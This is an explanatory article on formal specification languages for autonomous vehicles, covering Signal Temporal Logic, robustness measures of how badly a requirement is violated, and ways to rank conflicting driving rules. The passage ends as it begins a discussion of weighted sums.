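# Specification Languages for Autonomous Systems: Ranking Requirements, Measuring Violations and Handling Uncertainty

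## Why pass-or-fail requirements are not enough for autonomous systems

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless car, drone or warehouse robot, that makes decisions while it runs without an operator directing each one. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) defines a specification as a description of what a system should do. A formal specification puts that description into mathematics with a fixed meaning, so two people who check the same behaviour against it must reach the same verdict. The notation used to write a formal specification is called a specification language. Computer scientists developed such languages to check programs and digital circuits, and control engineers and roboticists later adopted them for machines that move.

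Classically, a behaviour either satisfies a specification or does not. This works well for a circuit, where a specification that nothing can satisfy is a mistake the designer should correct before production. But in ordinary driving on public roads, an autonomous vehicle sometimes has no available behaviour that satisfies every requirement, and it still has to do something.

Most requirements on a driverless car begin as prose for human readers. For example, a German traffic rule forbids endangering a following road user when changing lanes to overtake, and the researchers who formalised it had to choose their own measurable definition of "endangered". The British Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long. Sogokon and colleagues recount that a team checking an unmanned aircraft's control system against them formalised only three passages. In *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop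 series on trustworthy autonomous systems, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) call the lack of usable, unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification.

### The specification and the program

A specification is separate from the program meant to satisfy it. "Never touch another vehicle" restricts a car's behaviour but leaves open whether the car brakes, steers or waits, and whether hand-written code or a neural network picks the manoeuvre. The program can be enormous even when the requirement fits on one line. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes decision modules for driverless cars that could in principle have fewer than five internal states. As engineers patch odd cases, these modules grow into at least three interacting state machines with more than 20 states each, which are almost impossible to analyse.

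The same survey describes a fault that arose from the interaction of three software modules. One planned the path, another braked hard when the car strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a third limited the steering rate at low speed. On a tight turn facing a concrete barrier, the car could not steer sharply enough, so it strayed and braked, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each module worked as designed, so the fault shows up only when someone compares the whole car's motion with what the car should do.

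Several people and systems compare the car's behavior with its specification. The planner, which chooses how the car moves, searches for motion that meets the specification. A run-time monitor checks the actual motion and raises an alarm if it breaches the specification. Testers search, usually in simulation, for situations in which the car breaches it, a method called falsification. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues argue that a precise specification would give regulators an objective measure for validating vehicles, while leaving developers free to choose any implementation that meets it. A formal proof covers a mathematical model of the car, so it applies to the physical car only as far as the model is accurate.

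### Writing a requirement in Signal Temporal Logic

A specification applies to trajectories, which are complete records of how a system, sometimes together with its surroundings, behaves over a period of time. A car's trajectory gives its position, speed and heading at every instant, and often the same data for everyone nearby. The system's environment is everything it does not control, such as other drivers, pedestrians and weather.

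Temporal logic extends the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with operators that refer to time. Three of them carry most of the load:

- "Always p", written $G\,p$ or $\Box p$, holds when p is true at every moment.
- "Eventually p", written $F\,p$ or $\Diamond p$, holds when p is true at some moment, now or later.
- "p until q", written $p\,U\,q$, holds when q becomes true at some moment and p is true at every moment before that.

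*Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives the example $G(\textit{por} \rightarrow (\textit{sd}\;U\;\textit{pos}))$, which means that at all times, if a pedestrian is on the road, the car must slow down until she reaches the sidewalk. The formula is stricter than the English because $U$ ("until") requires that she does reach the sidewalk. If she stands in the road for the rest of the trajectory, the formula is violated however well the car behaves.

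Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is the version of this language for real-valued quantities and clock time. Its smallest formulas are inequalities of the form $f(x(t)) \geq 0$, where $x(t)$ is the state of the car and its surroundings at time $t$ and $f$ turns that state into a number. Larger formulas follow a short grammar, in which $\mu$ is such an inequality:

$$\varphi ::= \mu \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$$

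Every formula is an inequality, the negation of a formula, two formulas that must both hold, or two formulas joined by "until" with a time window. At time $t$, $\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ is true if $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment between $t+a$ and $t+b$ and $\varphi_1$ holds from $t$ up to that moment. The other two operators, "eventually" and "always", are abbreviations. "Eventually" is $F_{[a,b]}\varphi = \textit{true}\;U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, and "always" is $G_{[a,b]}\varphi = \neg F_{[a,b]}\neg\varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ never fails in the window.

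Take the English requirement "keep to the 65 mph limit for the next ten minutes". The relevant quantity is the car's speed $v(t)$ in miles per hour. Keeping to the limit at one instant means $65 - v(t) \geq 0$, and "for the next ten minutes" becomes an "always" over 600 seconds:

$$G_{[0,600]}\,(v(t) \leq 65)$$

Even this small translation settles points that the English left open, such as whether exactly 65 mph is allowed. But it gives the same failing result to a car that touches 66 mph for one second and a car that holds 110 mph for the whole ten minutes.

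### When every trajectory fails

A specification combines several requirements by joining them with "and". A trajectory is then acceptable only if it satisfies all of them, and in some situations no trajectory does.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) when a pedestrian steps into its lane 12 metres ahead. A solid line, which the car may not cross, runs beside the lane. If the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s², and we ignore reaction time, it will still be moving at $\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \cdot 7 \cdot 12} = \sqrt{57}$, or about 7.5 m/s, when it reaches the pedestrian. The car cannot stop in time, but it can miss her by swerving one metre over the line.

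| Trajectory | Speed at impact | Distance over the line | "Never hit a pedestrian" | "Never cross the line" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 15 m/s | 0 m | fail | pass | fail |
| Brake in lane | 7.5 m/s | 0 m | fail | pass | fail |
| Swerve | no impact | 1 m | pass | fail | fail |

The combined formula gives only the last column, which is the same in every row. A planner that searches for a satisfying trajectory will report that none exists, and a monitor will raise an alarm whatever the car does. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, who wrote specifications for nuTonomy's driverless cars, discuss a similar case with an obstacle and a double solid line in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). They drop the idea of infeasibility, pointing out that sometimes every possible outcome is catastrophic and the machine must still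 choose the least catastrophic one.

Official texts also conflict in this way. One Singapore driving handbook advises leaving a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues note that a car meeting a badly parked vehicle beside such a line may have to break one of these rules, unless the lane has room for both cars and the gap. If each car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane must be at least 4.6 metres wide, and most are narrower.

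Adding an exception to the rule, such as "do not cross the line unless someone is in the lane", works when the other lane is empty, but it also allows the car to steer into oncoming traffic. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) mentions a real incident in Romania in which someone fell onto the road, and a Tesla steered around the person into the opposing lane and hit an oncoming car.

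The same paper describes another conflict. On a highway with a 65 mph limit, most people drive at 80. A driverless car can obey the limit or keep up with traffic, and either choice may raise the risk of an accident. If "keeping up" means staying within 5 mph of the surrounding traffic, the car must drive at no more than 65 mph and at least 75 mph, so again no trajectory meets both requirements. Unlike in the example of a person lying in the road, reasonable people will disagree about which requirement should give way.

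### Importance and degree

In the pedestrian case, almost everyone would choose to swerve, because a person's life matters more than a painted line. The combined formula cannot express that judgement. $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ means the same as $\varphi_2 \wedge \varphi_1$, so listing a requirement first does not give it priority. A specification language for such situations has to express that some requirements matter more than others.

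A specification language must also express the *degree of violation*, because ranking requirements by importance cannot separate two actions with the same verdicts. Suppose an oncoming truck rules out the swerve. Holding speed and braking in the lane have identical entries in all three verdict columns, but braking cuts the impact energy to about a quarter, since that energy grows with the square of speed. Censi and colleagues make the same point about speeding. If a rule scores 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach, a car that has already broken the limit cannot improve its score by slowing down. It can if the rule counts the time spent above the limit. STL has a graded measure called robustness, which records the margin by which a formula holds or fails.

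A planner may have to weigh how important a rule is against how badly it is broken. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a driving scenario in which the planning problem had no solution while all rules were in force. Each violation is scored with a non-negative number that grows with its seriousness, and zero means full compliance. When the planner gave up the minimum-speed rule, it found a trajectory that broke only that rule, with a score of 0.646. A second trajectory broke the minimum-speed rule by only 0.111 but also strayed from its lane, with a score of 0.124. A pass-or-fail test rejects both trajectories, but which one is better depends on how much more lane keeping matters than speed.

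### Putting trajectories in order

A planner needs a way to compare trajectories, rather than a pass-or-fail verdict on each one. The weakest useful kind of comparison is a preorder, which is a relation that is reflexive and transitive. If $x \lesssim y$ means "x is at least as good as y", then reflexivity means that $x \lesssim x$ for every $x$, and transitivity means that $x \lesssim y$ and $y \lesssim z$ together imply $x \lesssim z$. Transitivity rules out cycles in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A, which would leave the planner without a best choice.

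Each of the three trajectories in the table can be given a pair of scores, its squared impact speed and the metres it travels over the line. Holding speed scores (225, 0), braking in lane (57, 0) and swerving (0, 1). Suppose first that nobody has ranked the two requirements, and that $x \lesssim y$ means x scores no worse than y on either. Braking is then better than holding speed. The swerve has a better first score than the other two but a worse second score, so it is incomparable with each of them, meaning neither better nor worse. A preorder also allows different trajectories to tie, as when two swerves begin at slightly different moments but end with equal scores.

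A lexicographic order removes the incomparable pairs by ranking the requirements strictly and comparing trajectories on the top requirement first, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter. The trajectory with the lower score on that requirement wins, and the next requirement counts only if the top scores are equal. If the pedestrian requirement ranks highest, the swerve comes first, then braking, then holding speed. If the line requirement ranks highest, braking comes first, then holding speed, then the swerve, so hitting the pedestrian at full speed ranks above touching the line. Both orders are mathematically valid, and the people who write the specification are responsible for choosing the right one.

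Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, applied a lexicographic comparison to cars that can reach their destination only by temporarily breaking a rule, as when something blocks the right lane. On the 65 mph highway, this method has the car drive at 65 if the legal limit ranks first, or at 75, the lowest speed that keeps up with traffic, if keeping up ranks first. No strict ranking of these two requirements yields 70, a compromise that numerical weights can produce. Rulebooks, the format that Censi and colleagues proposed, instead let authors leave some pairs of requirements unranked.

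### Two kinds of uncertainty

The scores in the example describe trajectories whose outcomes are already known, but a planner has to choose before it knows the outcome. Specifications therefore need a third feature, a way to express *uncertainty*. CPS-VO's *CAREER*, the public abstract of a US National Science Foundation award to Iowa State University that began in 2022, lists this need alongside unequal importance and degree of violation. The abstract attributes the uncertainty to components inside the system that learn from data and to unpredictable, uncooperative surroundings.

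Uncertainty about what the system sees comes from its sensors and from the software that interprets their data. A shape 12 metres ahead may be a pedestrian or a bin bag, and its estimated position may be off by half a metre. In most driverless cars, a neural network classifies such shapes. Topcu and colleagues expect that engineers may be able to prove properties of a car's control module, but that any verification of a neural perception module will be statistical, estimating how often the module is right rather than proving that it always is.

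Even perfect sensors cannot remove uncertainty about what others will do, such as whether a person on the sidewalk is about to trip. If a pass-or-fail requirement such as "never hit a pedestrian" must hold for everything pedestrians might conceivably do, it rejects nearly every useful trajectory on a street with a sidewalk. On the highway, neither 65 nor 80 mph makes a crash certain, and the choice between them depends on how likely the drivers behind are to brake late and how much risk is acceptable.

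Those likelihoods also depend on the car's own behaviour. Wongpiromsarn observes that a pedestrian may be more likely to step out if a car slows down near a crosswalk than if it speeds up. A planner must therefore predict the pedestrian's behaviour separately for each trajectory it considers.

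## Measuring how badly a requirement is violated

To choose the less severe of two violations, a planner needs a number for how severe each one is. In STL, that number is robustness, the margin by which a formula holds (positive) or fails (negative). Researchers have proposed many versions of robustness. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), the version most commonly used in testing and monitoring is built from minimums and maximums, and most others are attempts to fix its faults.

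### The standard robustness score

The calculation follows the structure of the formula, starting from its smallest parts. Let $\rho(\varphi, t)$ be the robustness of formula $\varphi$ at time $t$ on a given trajectory. Then:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x) \geq 0,\; t) &= f(x(t)) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\; t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\; t) &= \min(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)) \\
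\rho(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2,\; t) &= \max(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)) \\
\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\; t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\; t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')
\end{aligned}
$$

The score of a basic inequality is the margin by which it holds or fails. "And" takes the smaller of its two parts' scores, because both parts have to hold, and "or" takes the larger, because one is enough. "Always" takes the lowest score over every moment in the window, like a long "and", and "eventually" takes the highest, like a long "or". For "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$", each moment in the window gets the smaller of $\varphi_2$'s score at that moment and $\varphi_1$'s lowest score before it, and the formula's score is the highest of these.

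Suppose the speed limit is 15 m/s and a car's speed $v$, read once a second, is 12, 16, 14 and 13 m/s. The margin, $15 - v$, is then 3, −1, 1 and 2. The requirement "always within the limit" scores the minimum, −1, and "eventually within the limit" scores the maximum, 3.

*Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) states that a trajectory satisfies the formula if this score is strictly positive and violates it if the score is strictly negative. If the score is zero, the trajectory may do either. At exactly 15 m/s, for example, "the speed is at most 15 m/s" and its negation both score 0, though only the first is true.

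The size of the score also shows by how much the requirement is met or violated. If a car scores 2 on the speed limit, every reading could rise by up to 2 m/s without a breach, which is useful when the speedometer is imprecise. A car that scores −1 would comply if the limit were 1 m/s higher.

Compliant trajectories can have positive robustness, so robustness $\rho$ must be converted before it can serve as a violation score. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses $-\min(0, \rho)$, which sets positive robustness to zero and flips the sign of negative robustness.

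### What the minimum leaves out

Suppose a second car drives at 16 m/s for all four readings. Its margins are all −1, so it also scores −1. Its excess speed adds up to 4 over the readings, compared with 1 for the first car. The scores are the same because the standard score depends only on how much the limit would have to rise for a car to comply, which is 1 m/s for both.

Scoring a trajectory by its worst moment can fail to reward a planner for ending a violation. Halder and colleagues drew 21 possible trajectories for a car overtaking a broken-down vehicle and scored them on staying in lane. Once the car was outside its lane, all the trajectories that steered back towards it got the same standard score, whether they returned at once or drifted back slowly, because they shared the same worst moment.

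The minimum also ignores all but the lowest score when it combines requirements. Suppose the second car must stay at least 1 metre from parked vehicles and passes one at 0.2 metres. The clearance requirement scores $0.2 - 1 = -0.8$, and the two requirements together score $\min(-1, -0.8) = -1$. The combined score would still be −1 if the car had passed five metres away or had just touched the parked vehicle.

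That minimum also compares metres per second with metres. If the engineer writes the clearance in centimetres, its margin becomes −80 and determines the joint score, even though the car's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Counting time as well as size

Time robustness measures the margin in time instead of speed or distance. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as the largest shift, earlier or later, that leaves the verdict on a trajectory unchanged. If each speed reading covers one second, the first car's one-second breach scores −1 second and the second car's breach scores −4 seconds. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues, 2023) lets some parts of a formula shift earlier while others shift later, as when one robot is ahead of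 schedule and another is behind. Previous definitions shifted everything in the same direction.

Time robustness does account for how long a breach lasts, but it ignores how large the breach is. Speeding at 30 m/s for one second scores the same as speeding at 16 m/s for one second. Time robustness still takes the minimum over all moments, so only the longest unbroken breach counts, and ten separate one-second breaches score the same as one. The minimum has a similar effect across subtasks. In an example from *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (2022), one failed subtask determines the time score of the whole task even though the trajectory completes the other.

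Halder and colleagues compare several scores that account for how long a breach lasts and how large it is. Two come from Finkeldei and colleagues' 2025 work on traffic-rule monitoring. The duration score is the negative of the share of readings in breach. The duration-severity score is the average size of the breach over all readings, counting compliant ones as zero.

Halder and colleagues also introduce a score called space-left-time robustness. For each moment of a breach, it is calculated by adding the size of the breach $\tau$ steps later to $w\tau/K$, where $K$ is the length of the planning horizon in steps and $w$ is a weight. This sum is computed over the rest of that unbroken breach, and the largest sum, with a minus sign, is the value for that moment. The usual minimums and maximums then combine the values for individual moments into a score for the requirement. The table shows these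 scores for both cars and for a third car that briefly drives at 30 m/s.

| Score for "always within 15 m/s" | 12, 16, 14, 13 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 12, 30, 14, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robustness | −1 | −1 | −15 |
| Time robustness, in seconds | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Duration | −0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Duration-severity | −0.25 | −1 | −3.75 |
| Space-left-time, with $w = 3$ | −1 | −4 | −15 |

Only the last two scores separate all three cars. A drawback of space-left-time robustness is that it requires a weight, $w$, to set how much the duration of a violation counts relative to its size. The planner reduces the size of a violation when $w$ is small and the duration when $w$ is large. The extra computing time is modest. Scoring lane keeping on one trajectory took 1.64 microseconds instead of 0.87, and the planner's total time per step rose from about 355 to 377 milliseconds.

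Halder and colleagues also tried the scores in a simulated intersection where the car had to move aside for an ambulance. With combined time robustness, the car drove off the road and did not return. The planner looked only three seconds ahead, so all trajectories that stayed out of the lane for those three seconds had equally long violations, however far out they went. With space-left-time robustness, the car moved aside quickly and returned to its lane.

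Another repair changes the formula and leaves the score largely alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator $C^{\tau}_{I}\,\varphi$, which holds if $\varphi$ is true for a total of at least $\tau$ time units within the window $I$, whether or not those units are consecutive. Their example is an electrical standard for solar panels and other small generators. In any one-minute window, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for no more than 1.6 milliseconds in total. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a minute has 600,000 steps, so the voltage must stay below 1.7 for at least 599,984 of them:

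$$C^{599984}_{[0,600000]}\,(v < 1.7)$$

Ordinary STL can express such a requirement for a short window of separate readings by listing every acceptable combination, although Chen and colleagues argue that it cannot. For example, "within the limit for at least three of four readings" needs only four alternatives joined by "or". For 600,000 readings the list would be impossibly long, so the operator is still useful. The new score keeps the exact link between its sign and whether the requirement is satisfied. However, it is a single margin from within the window, not a running total, and someone has to decide how much accumulated time is too much.

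### Averages, sums and smooth approximations

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta designed their arithmetic-geometric mean (AGM) robustness to use every moment and every part of a formula. They first scale all signals to lie between −1 and 1. If $m$ requirements joined by "and" all hold, with scores $\eta_1, \dots, \eta_m$, the joint score is

$$\sqrt[m]{(1+\eta_1)(1+\eta_2)\cdots(1+\eta_m)} - 1$$

If any of the combined requirements fails, the joint score is the average of their scores, with each satisfied requirement counting as zero. "Always" combines the scores from different moments in the same way, so a failed speed limit gets the duration-severity score from the table, apart from scaling. The score always has the same sign as standard robustness. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) extends the method to continuous time by replacing the sums with integrals,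 and proves that the signs still agree.

Averaging works well over time, but averaging across different requirements can make a serious violation look mild. Halder and colleagues give the example of one requirement that fails badly, at −100, and another that just holds, at 0.1. A score that averages violations gives −50 for the pair. If the car also meets eight more requirements, the average becomes −10, even though the violation has not changed.

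The average also depends on how the author groups the formula. Suppose the first of three requirements scores −0.6 and the other two hold, scoring 0. Averaging all three at once gives −0.2. Averaging the first two and then averaging the result with the third gives −0.15, while starting with the last two gives −0.3, even though the three formulas are logically equivalent. Space-left-time robustness avoids this by using minimums and maximums to combine requirements and mixing size with duration only inside each basic inequality.

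*Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2019) uses sums instead. It mainly changes the score for "eventually", where standard robustness records only the best moment. In one example, a signal must enter the band between 1 and 3 within ten time steps. Two signals both reach the middle of the band, so both have a standard score of 1. The one that gets there sooner and stays longer has a cumulative score of 7.5, against 2.5 for the other. A planner that maximises the cumulative score therefore tries to reach its goal early and stay there.

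The extra margin helped when the researchers added random noise to a simulated system. Controls chosen with the cumulative score met the specification in 44.9% of about 330 runs, compared with 10.5% of about 270 runs for controls chosen with the standard score.

The cumulative score is much less useful for measuring violations. Good and bad moments would cancel out in a single sum, so Haghighi and colleagues keep separate positive and negative totals. The positive total is zero whenever the formula fails, so it is the same for all three speeding cars. The negative total can be below zero even when the formula holds, since a car that eventually reaches its goal has spent some time away from it. "Always" is also no longer equivalent to "never not", so specification writers have to rewrite some formulas before using the method.

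Smooth approximations deal with a different problem. Standard robustness depends on a single worst moment and has a kink wherever the worst moment changes, which makes it hard to improve by following its gradient. A common replacement for the minimum of $a_1, \dots, a_m$ is

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(e^{-\beta a_1} + \cdots + e^{-\beta a_m}\right)$$

The smooth minimum is never above the true minimum and at most $\ln(m)/\beta$ below it. With $\beta = 10$ and 600 readings, that gap can reach 0.64. A car that stays exactly 0.1 m/s under the limit for all 600 readings would then score −0.54, which wrongly indicates speeding. The matching formula for the maximum errs upwards, so an "eventually" requirement can get a positive score even if the event never happens. Raising $\beta$ shrinks both errors but brings the kinks back.

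Some of these scores therefore guarantee the link between sign and satisfaction in only one direction. Halder and colleagues require at least that every violating trajectory gets a negative score, so that the planner never overlooks a violation. If compliant trajectories can also get negative scores, the planner may give up something valuable to fix a nonexistent violation.

### Degrees of violation without numbers

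Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, grade violations by how often they happen. Linear temporal logic is an older relative of STL that works with true-or-false statements over an endless sequence of steps. In their version, "always p" has five possible values:

- 1111: p holds at every step.
- 0111: p fails at finitely many steps.
- 0011: p fails infinitely often and also holds infinitely often.
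- 0001: p holds at only finitely many steps, but at least one.
- 0000: p never holds.

The grades are useful for requirements that depend on the environment. Take the requirement "if other drivers always keep to their lanes, the car always keeps its distance". In ordinary logic, one drifting driver makes the "if" part false, so the requirement is met whatever the car does. *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics* (2018) explains that the robust version holds fully only when the car violates its part no more severely than the other drivers violate theirs. If other drivers leave their lanes finitely many times, the car may fail to keep its distance only finitely many times.

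The grades need no units or weights, and their first digit is the ordinary true-or-false verdict. But a one-second breach and an hour-long breach both get 0111 if the car complies from then on, so the grades cannot distinguish the cars in the table. They suit systems that run indefinitely, such as a server or a patrolling robot, better than a car planning its next three seconds. Checking takes exponential time, as it does for ordinary linear temporal logic, but the exponential in the known upper bound has base 5 instead of 2.

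### Incompatible units

None of these repairs makes quantities in different units comparable, such as metres and metres per second. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must stay at least 2,000 millimetres from a wall and keep the temperature at 18 degrees or more. A joint score of −20 might mean that the robot is 20 millimetres too close to the wall or that the room is 20 degrees too cold.

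Scaling every signal to a common range, as AGM robustness does, removes the units, but an engineer still has to choose each signal's scale, and that choice can change which violation scores as worse. Suppose she divides speeds by 50 m/s. AGM robustness halves the resulting margin, so driving at 16 m/s in a 15 m/s zone scores −0.01. If she divides distances by 100 metres, a clearance 0.8 metres too small scores −0.004, a lesser violation than the speeding. If she divides them by 10 metres, the same clearance scores −0.04, four times worse than the speeding. Halder and colleagues face the same problem with their twelve driving rules, which measure distances, speeds and accelerations. They set an upper value for most of the rules by hand and leave automatic scaling to future work.

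Even when measured in the same unit, deviations of the same size may not be equally bad. Grover and colleagues describe a robot in a corridor. Where the robot has a margin of 50 centimetres, being 10 centimetres off course is fine, but being 40 off is close to a collision. In a wide part of the corridor, being 40 centimetres off course is normal. A single threshold cannot capture both situations, and covering each one separately makes the formula long and clumsy.

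Their alternative describes a desired path and an acceptable spread around it, both of which can change over time. If the spread is 10 centimetres in the narrow part of the corridor and 40 in the wide part, a 40-centimetre deviation is four times the spread in the narrow part and equal to it in the wide part. An engineer can estimate both the path and the spread from recordings of people walking the corridor, but the method then depends on good recordings. Its basic grammar has no "not", and the learning software is a prototype.

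### Scores designed for one rule

STL calculates robustness the same way whatever a formula is about. Another approach is to design a separate score for each rule, based on what makes breaking that rule bad. Censi and colleagues define a rule as such a score, a function that assigns every trajectory a non-negative number. They advise people who write rules to pay particular attention to what the car should do when it has to break one.

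For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing driving software in simulation, uses a related score: the energy the car loses plus the energy the person gains, added up over everyone the car hits. If the car in the earlier pedestrian example weighs 1,500 kg and the pedestrian 75 kg, and both move on at the same speed after the impact, holding speed scores about 23 kilojoules and braking in the lane about 6. Because the score adds up energy, hitting two people with 10 kilojoules each counts the same as hitting one with 20, and whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that is right.

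For speeding, Censi and colleagues propose multiplying the time above the limit by the highest excess. This gives the three cars in the table different scores, but it exaggerates short peaks. A car that drives 30 km/h over the limit for one second and 1 km/h over it for the next 59 scores $60 \times 30 = 1800$, the same as a car that drives 30 km/h over for the whole minute. Adding up the excess second by second gives the first car 89 and the second 1800. Chang and colleagues instead square the highest excess, which penalises large breaches heavily but ignores duration, so the car that briefly touched 16 m/s is again tied with the one that held 16 m/s throughout.

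Chang and colleagues score how far a car has left the drivable area by adding the area of the car that lies outside the road to the square of the distance between the car and the road. The area alone stops increasing once the whole car is off the road. For a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, it stays at 8.1 square metres whether the car stops just past the edge or continues into a field. With the squared distance added, the car scores 9.1 one metre beyond the edge and 33.1 five metres beyond it. Squaring the distance also means that both terms are in square metres.

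The benchmark has 19 rules, and the scores for seven of them show how much the measures vary:

| Rule | What the score measures | How it combines moments |
|---|---|---|
| Do not hit pedestrians or cyclists | Energy, in joules | Total over the people hit |
| Stay on the drivable area | Area outside plus squared distance | Worst moment |
| Stay on the correct side of the road | Area on the wrong side | Sum |
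| Keep clear of the vehicle ahead | Missing distance, in metres | Worst moment |
| Keep to the speed limit | Squared excess speed | Worst moment |
| Stay in lane | Time steps outside the lane | Count |
| Reach the destination | Area outside the target plus squared distance | Best moment |

The destination rule uses the best moment because the car only has to arrive once, which is also why "eventually" uses a maximum. Some rules in the benchmark have no passing level. The lane-centring rule, for example, adds up the car's distance from the centre line, and hardly any real trajectory scores zero. Chang and colleagues note that choosing a threshold turns such a measure into an STL requirement.

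Scores designed in this way can reflect actual harm, but each must be justified and tested separately. Joules, metres and time steps still have no common scale, so engineers can only use the scores together by converting between units or by ranking the rules so that no conversion is needed.

### From one instant to the whole trajectory

A clearance rule applies at every instant and to every road user nearby. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, score violations of such a rule in three stages. The instantaneous metric measures how badly the car breaks the rule at one moment with respect to one instance, a particular pedestrian, vehicle or object such as a stop line. The instance metric combines those values over time for that instance. The total metric combines the instance metrics into one number for the trajectory.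 All three lie between 0 and 1.

At each stage, the specification's author chooses how to combine the values, and the choice can reverse the ranking of two trajectories. Suppose a car must stay at least 1 metre from each of two pedestrians, and a sensor measures both distances four times. On the first trajectory, the car is 0.2 metres from one pedestrian at a single reading and otherwise keeps its distance. On the second, it is 0.7 metres from both pedestrians at all four readings. The car is therefore 0.8 metres too close once on the first trajectory and 0.3 metres too close eight times on the second. The first trajectory ranks worse if the author takes the largest violation, while the second ranks worse if the author adds the violations, which total 2.4 metres.

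| Way of combining | One close pass | Two long, wider passes | Better trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst moment, worst pedestrian | 0.8 | 0.3 | Wider passes |
| Worst moment for each pedestrian, then sum | 0.8 | 0.6 | Wider passes |
| Sum over moments and pedestrians | 0.8 | 2.4 | Close pass |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 0.8 | 0.85 | Close pass |

The last row uses one of the $L_p$ norms, which raise each value to the power $p$, add the results and take the $p$-th root. The result is the ordinary sum when $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. In this example the preference switches at about $p = 2.1$.

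Chang and colleagues measure violations of clearance from vehicles at the worst moment and test a sum over time as an alternative. Using the worst moment favours trajectories without any very close pass, while using the sum penalises a car that is slightly too close for a long time. In their data, switching to the sum changed the preferred trajectory in only six pairs and hardly affected agreement with human judgement. The worst moment is the more natural choice for clearance, because one very close pass can become a collision. A sum makes more sense for driving on the wrong side of the road, where every additional second adds danger.

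Sums have two practical problems. First, the first trajectory's score would roughly double if the sensor took readings twice as often, unless the author multiplies each value by the time between readings. Second, to keep the total between 0 and 1, as Xiao and colleagues do, an author has to divide it by something. Dividing by both the number of readings and the number of pedestrians gives 0.1 for the close pass, but the same pass would score less than 0.02 if ten more pedestrians were standing far away. This makes it misleading to compare scores from a busy street and an empty one, though it does not matter when comparing two equally long trajectories in the same scene.

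### Scaling severity by rarity

In a June 2026 talk, Soheil Sohrabi of General Motors proposed a way to put different violations on one scale. His continuous score would replace pass-or-fail measures and rise as the behaviour becomes rarer among human drivers. It uses extreme value theory, which estimates the probability of events so rare that little or no data exists about them. The talk is listed in the programme of the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium workshop *Behavior Taxonomies and Rulebooks for Safety-Assured Autonomous Driving* (2026).

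The abstract gives no formula, but a simple one shows how such a score could work. Suppose one human driver in 100 passes cyclists with less than 80 centimetres to spare, and one in 10,000 with less than 30. Counting the zeros in 100 and 10,000 gives severities of 2 and 4. Exceeding a certain speed limit by 50 km/h also has a severity of 4 if one driver in 10,000 does it. Violations measured in different units can be compared because each is converted to a probability, and the scale is non-linear without anyone having to choose a curve.

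However, a score based on rarity would also be high for unusual behavior that is fairly safe, such as stopping on an empty road to let a family of ducks cross. A more serious problem is that a dangerous habit shared by most drivers would get a low score. On the 65 mph highway where most people drive at 80, a car doing 80 would score close to zero, and a car obeying the limit could score higher.

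## Expressing importance with weights, exceptions and strict ranking

To decide whether to brake hard or cross a solid line, a car needs both violation scores and a specification that records which requirement matters more. Engineers can give requirements numerical weights, make some of them absolute, write exceptions into them, or rank them strictly.

### Weighted sums

Halder and colleagues describe weights as the most common way to set priorities. Each rule $i$ gets a positive weight $w_i$, and the planner looks for the trajectory $x$ with the lowest total

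$$J(x) = w_1 r_1(x) + w_2 r_2(x) + \cdots + w_n r_n(x),$$

where $r_i(x)$ is the trajectory's violation score on rule $i$.

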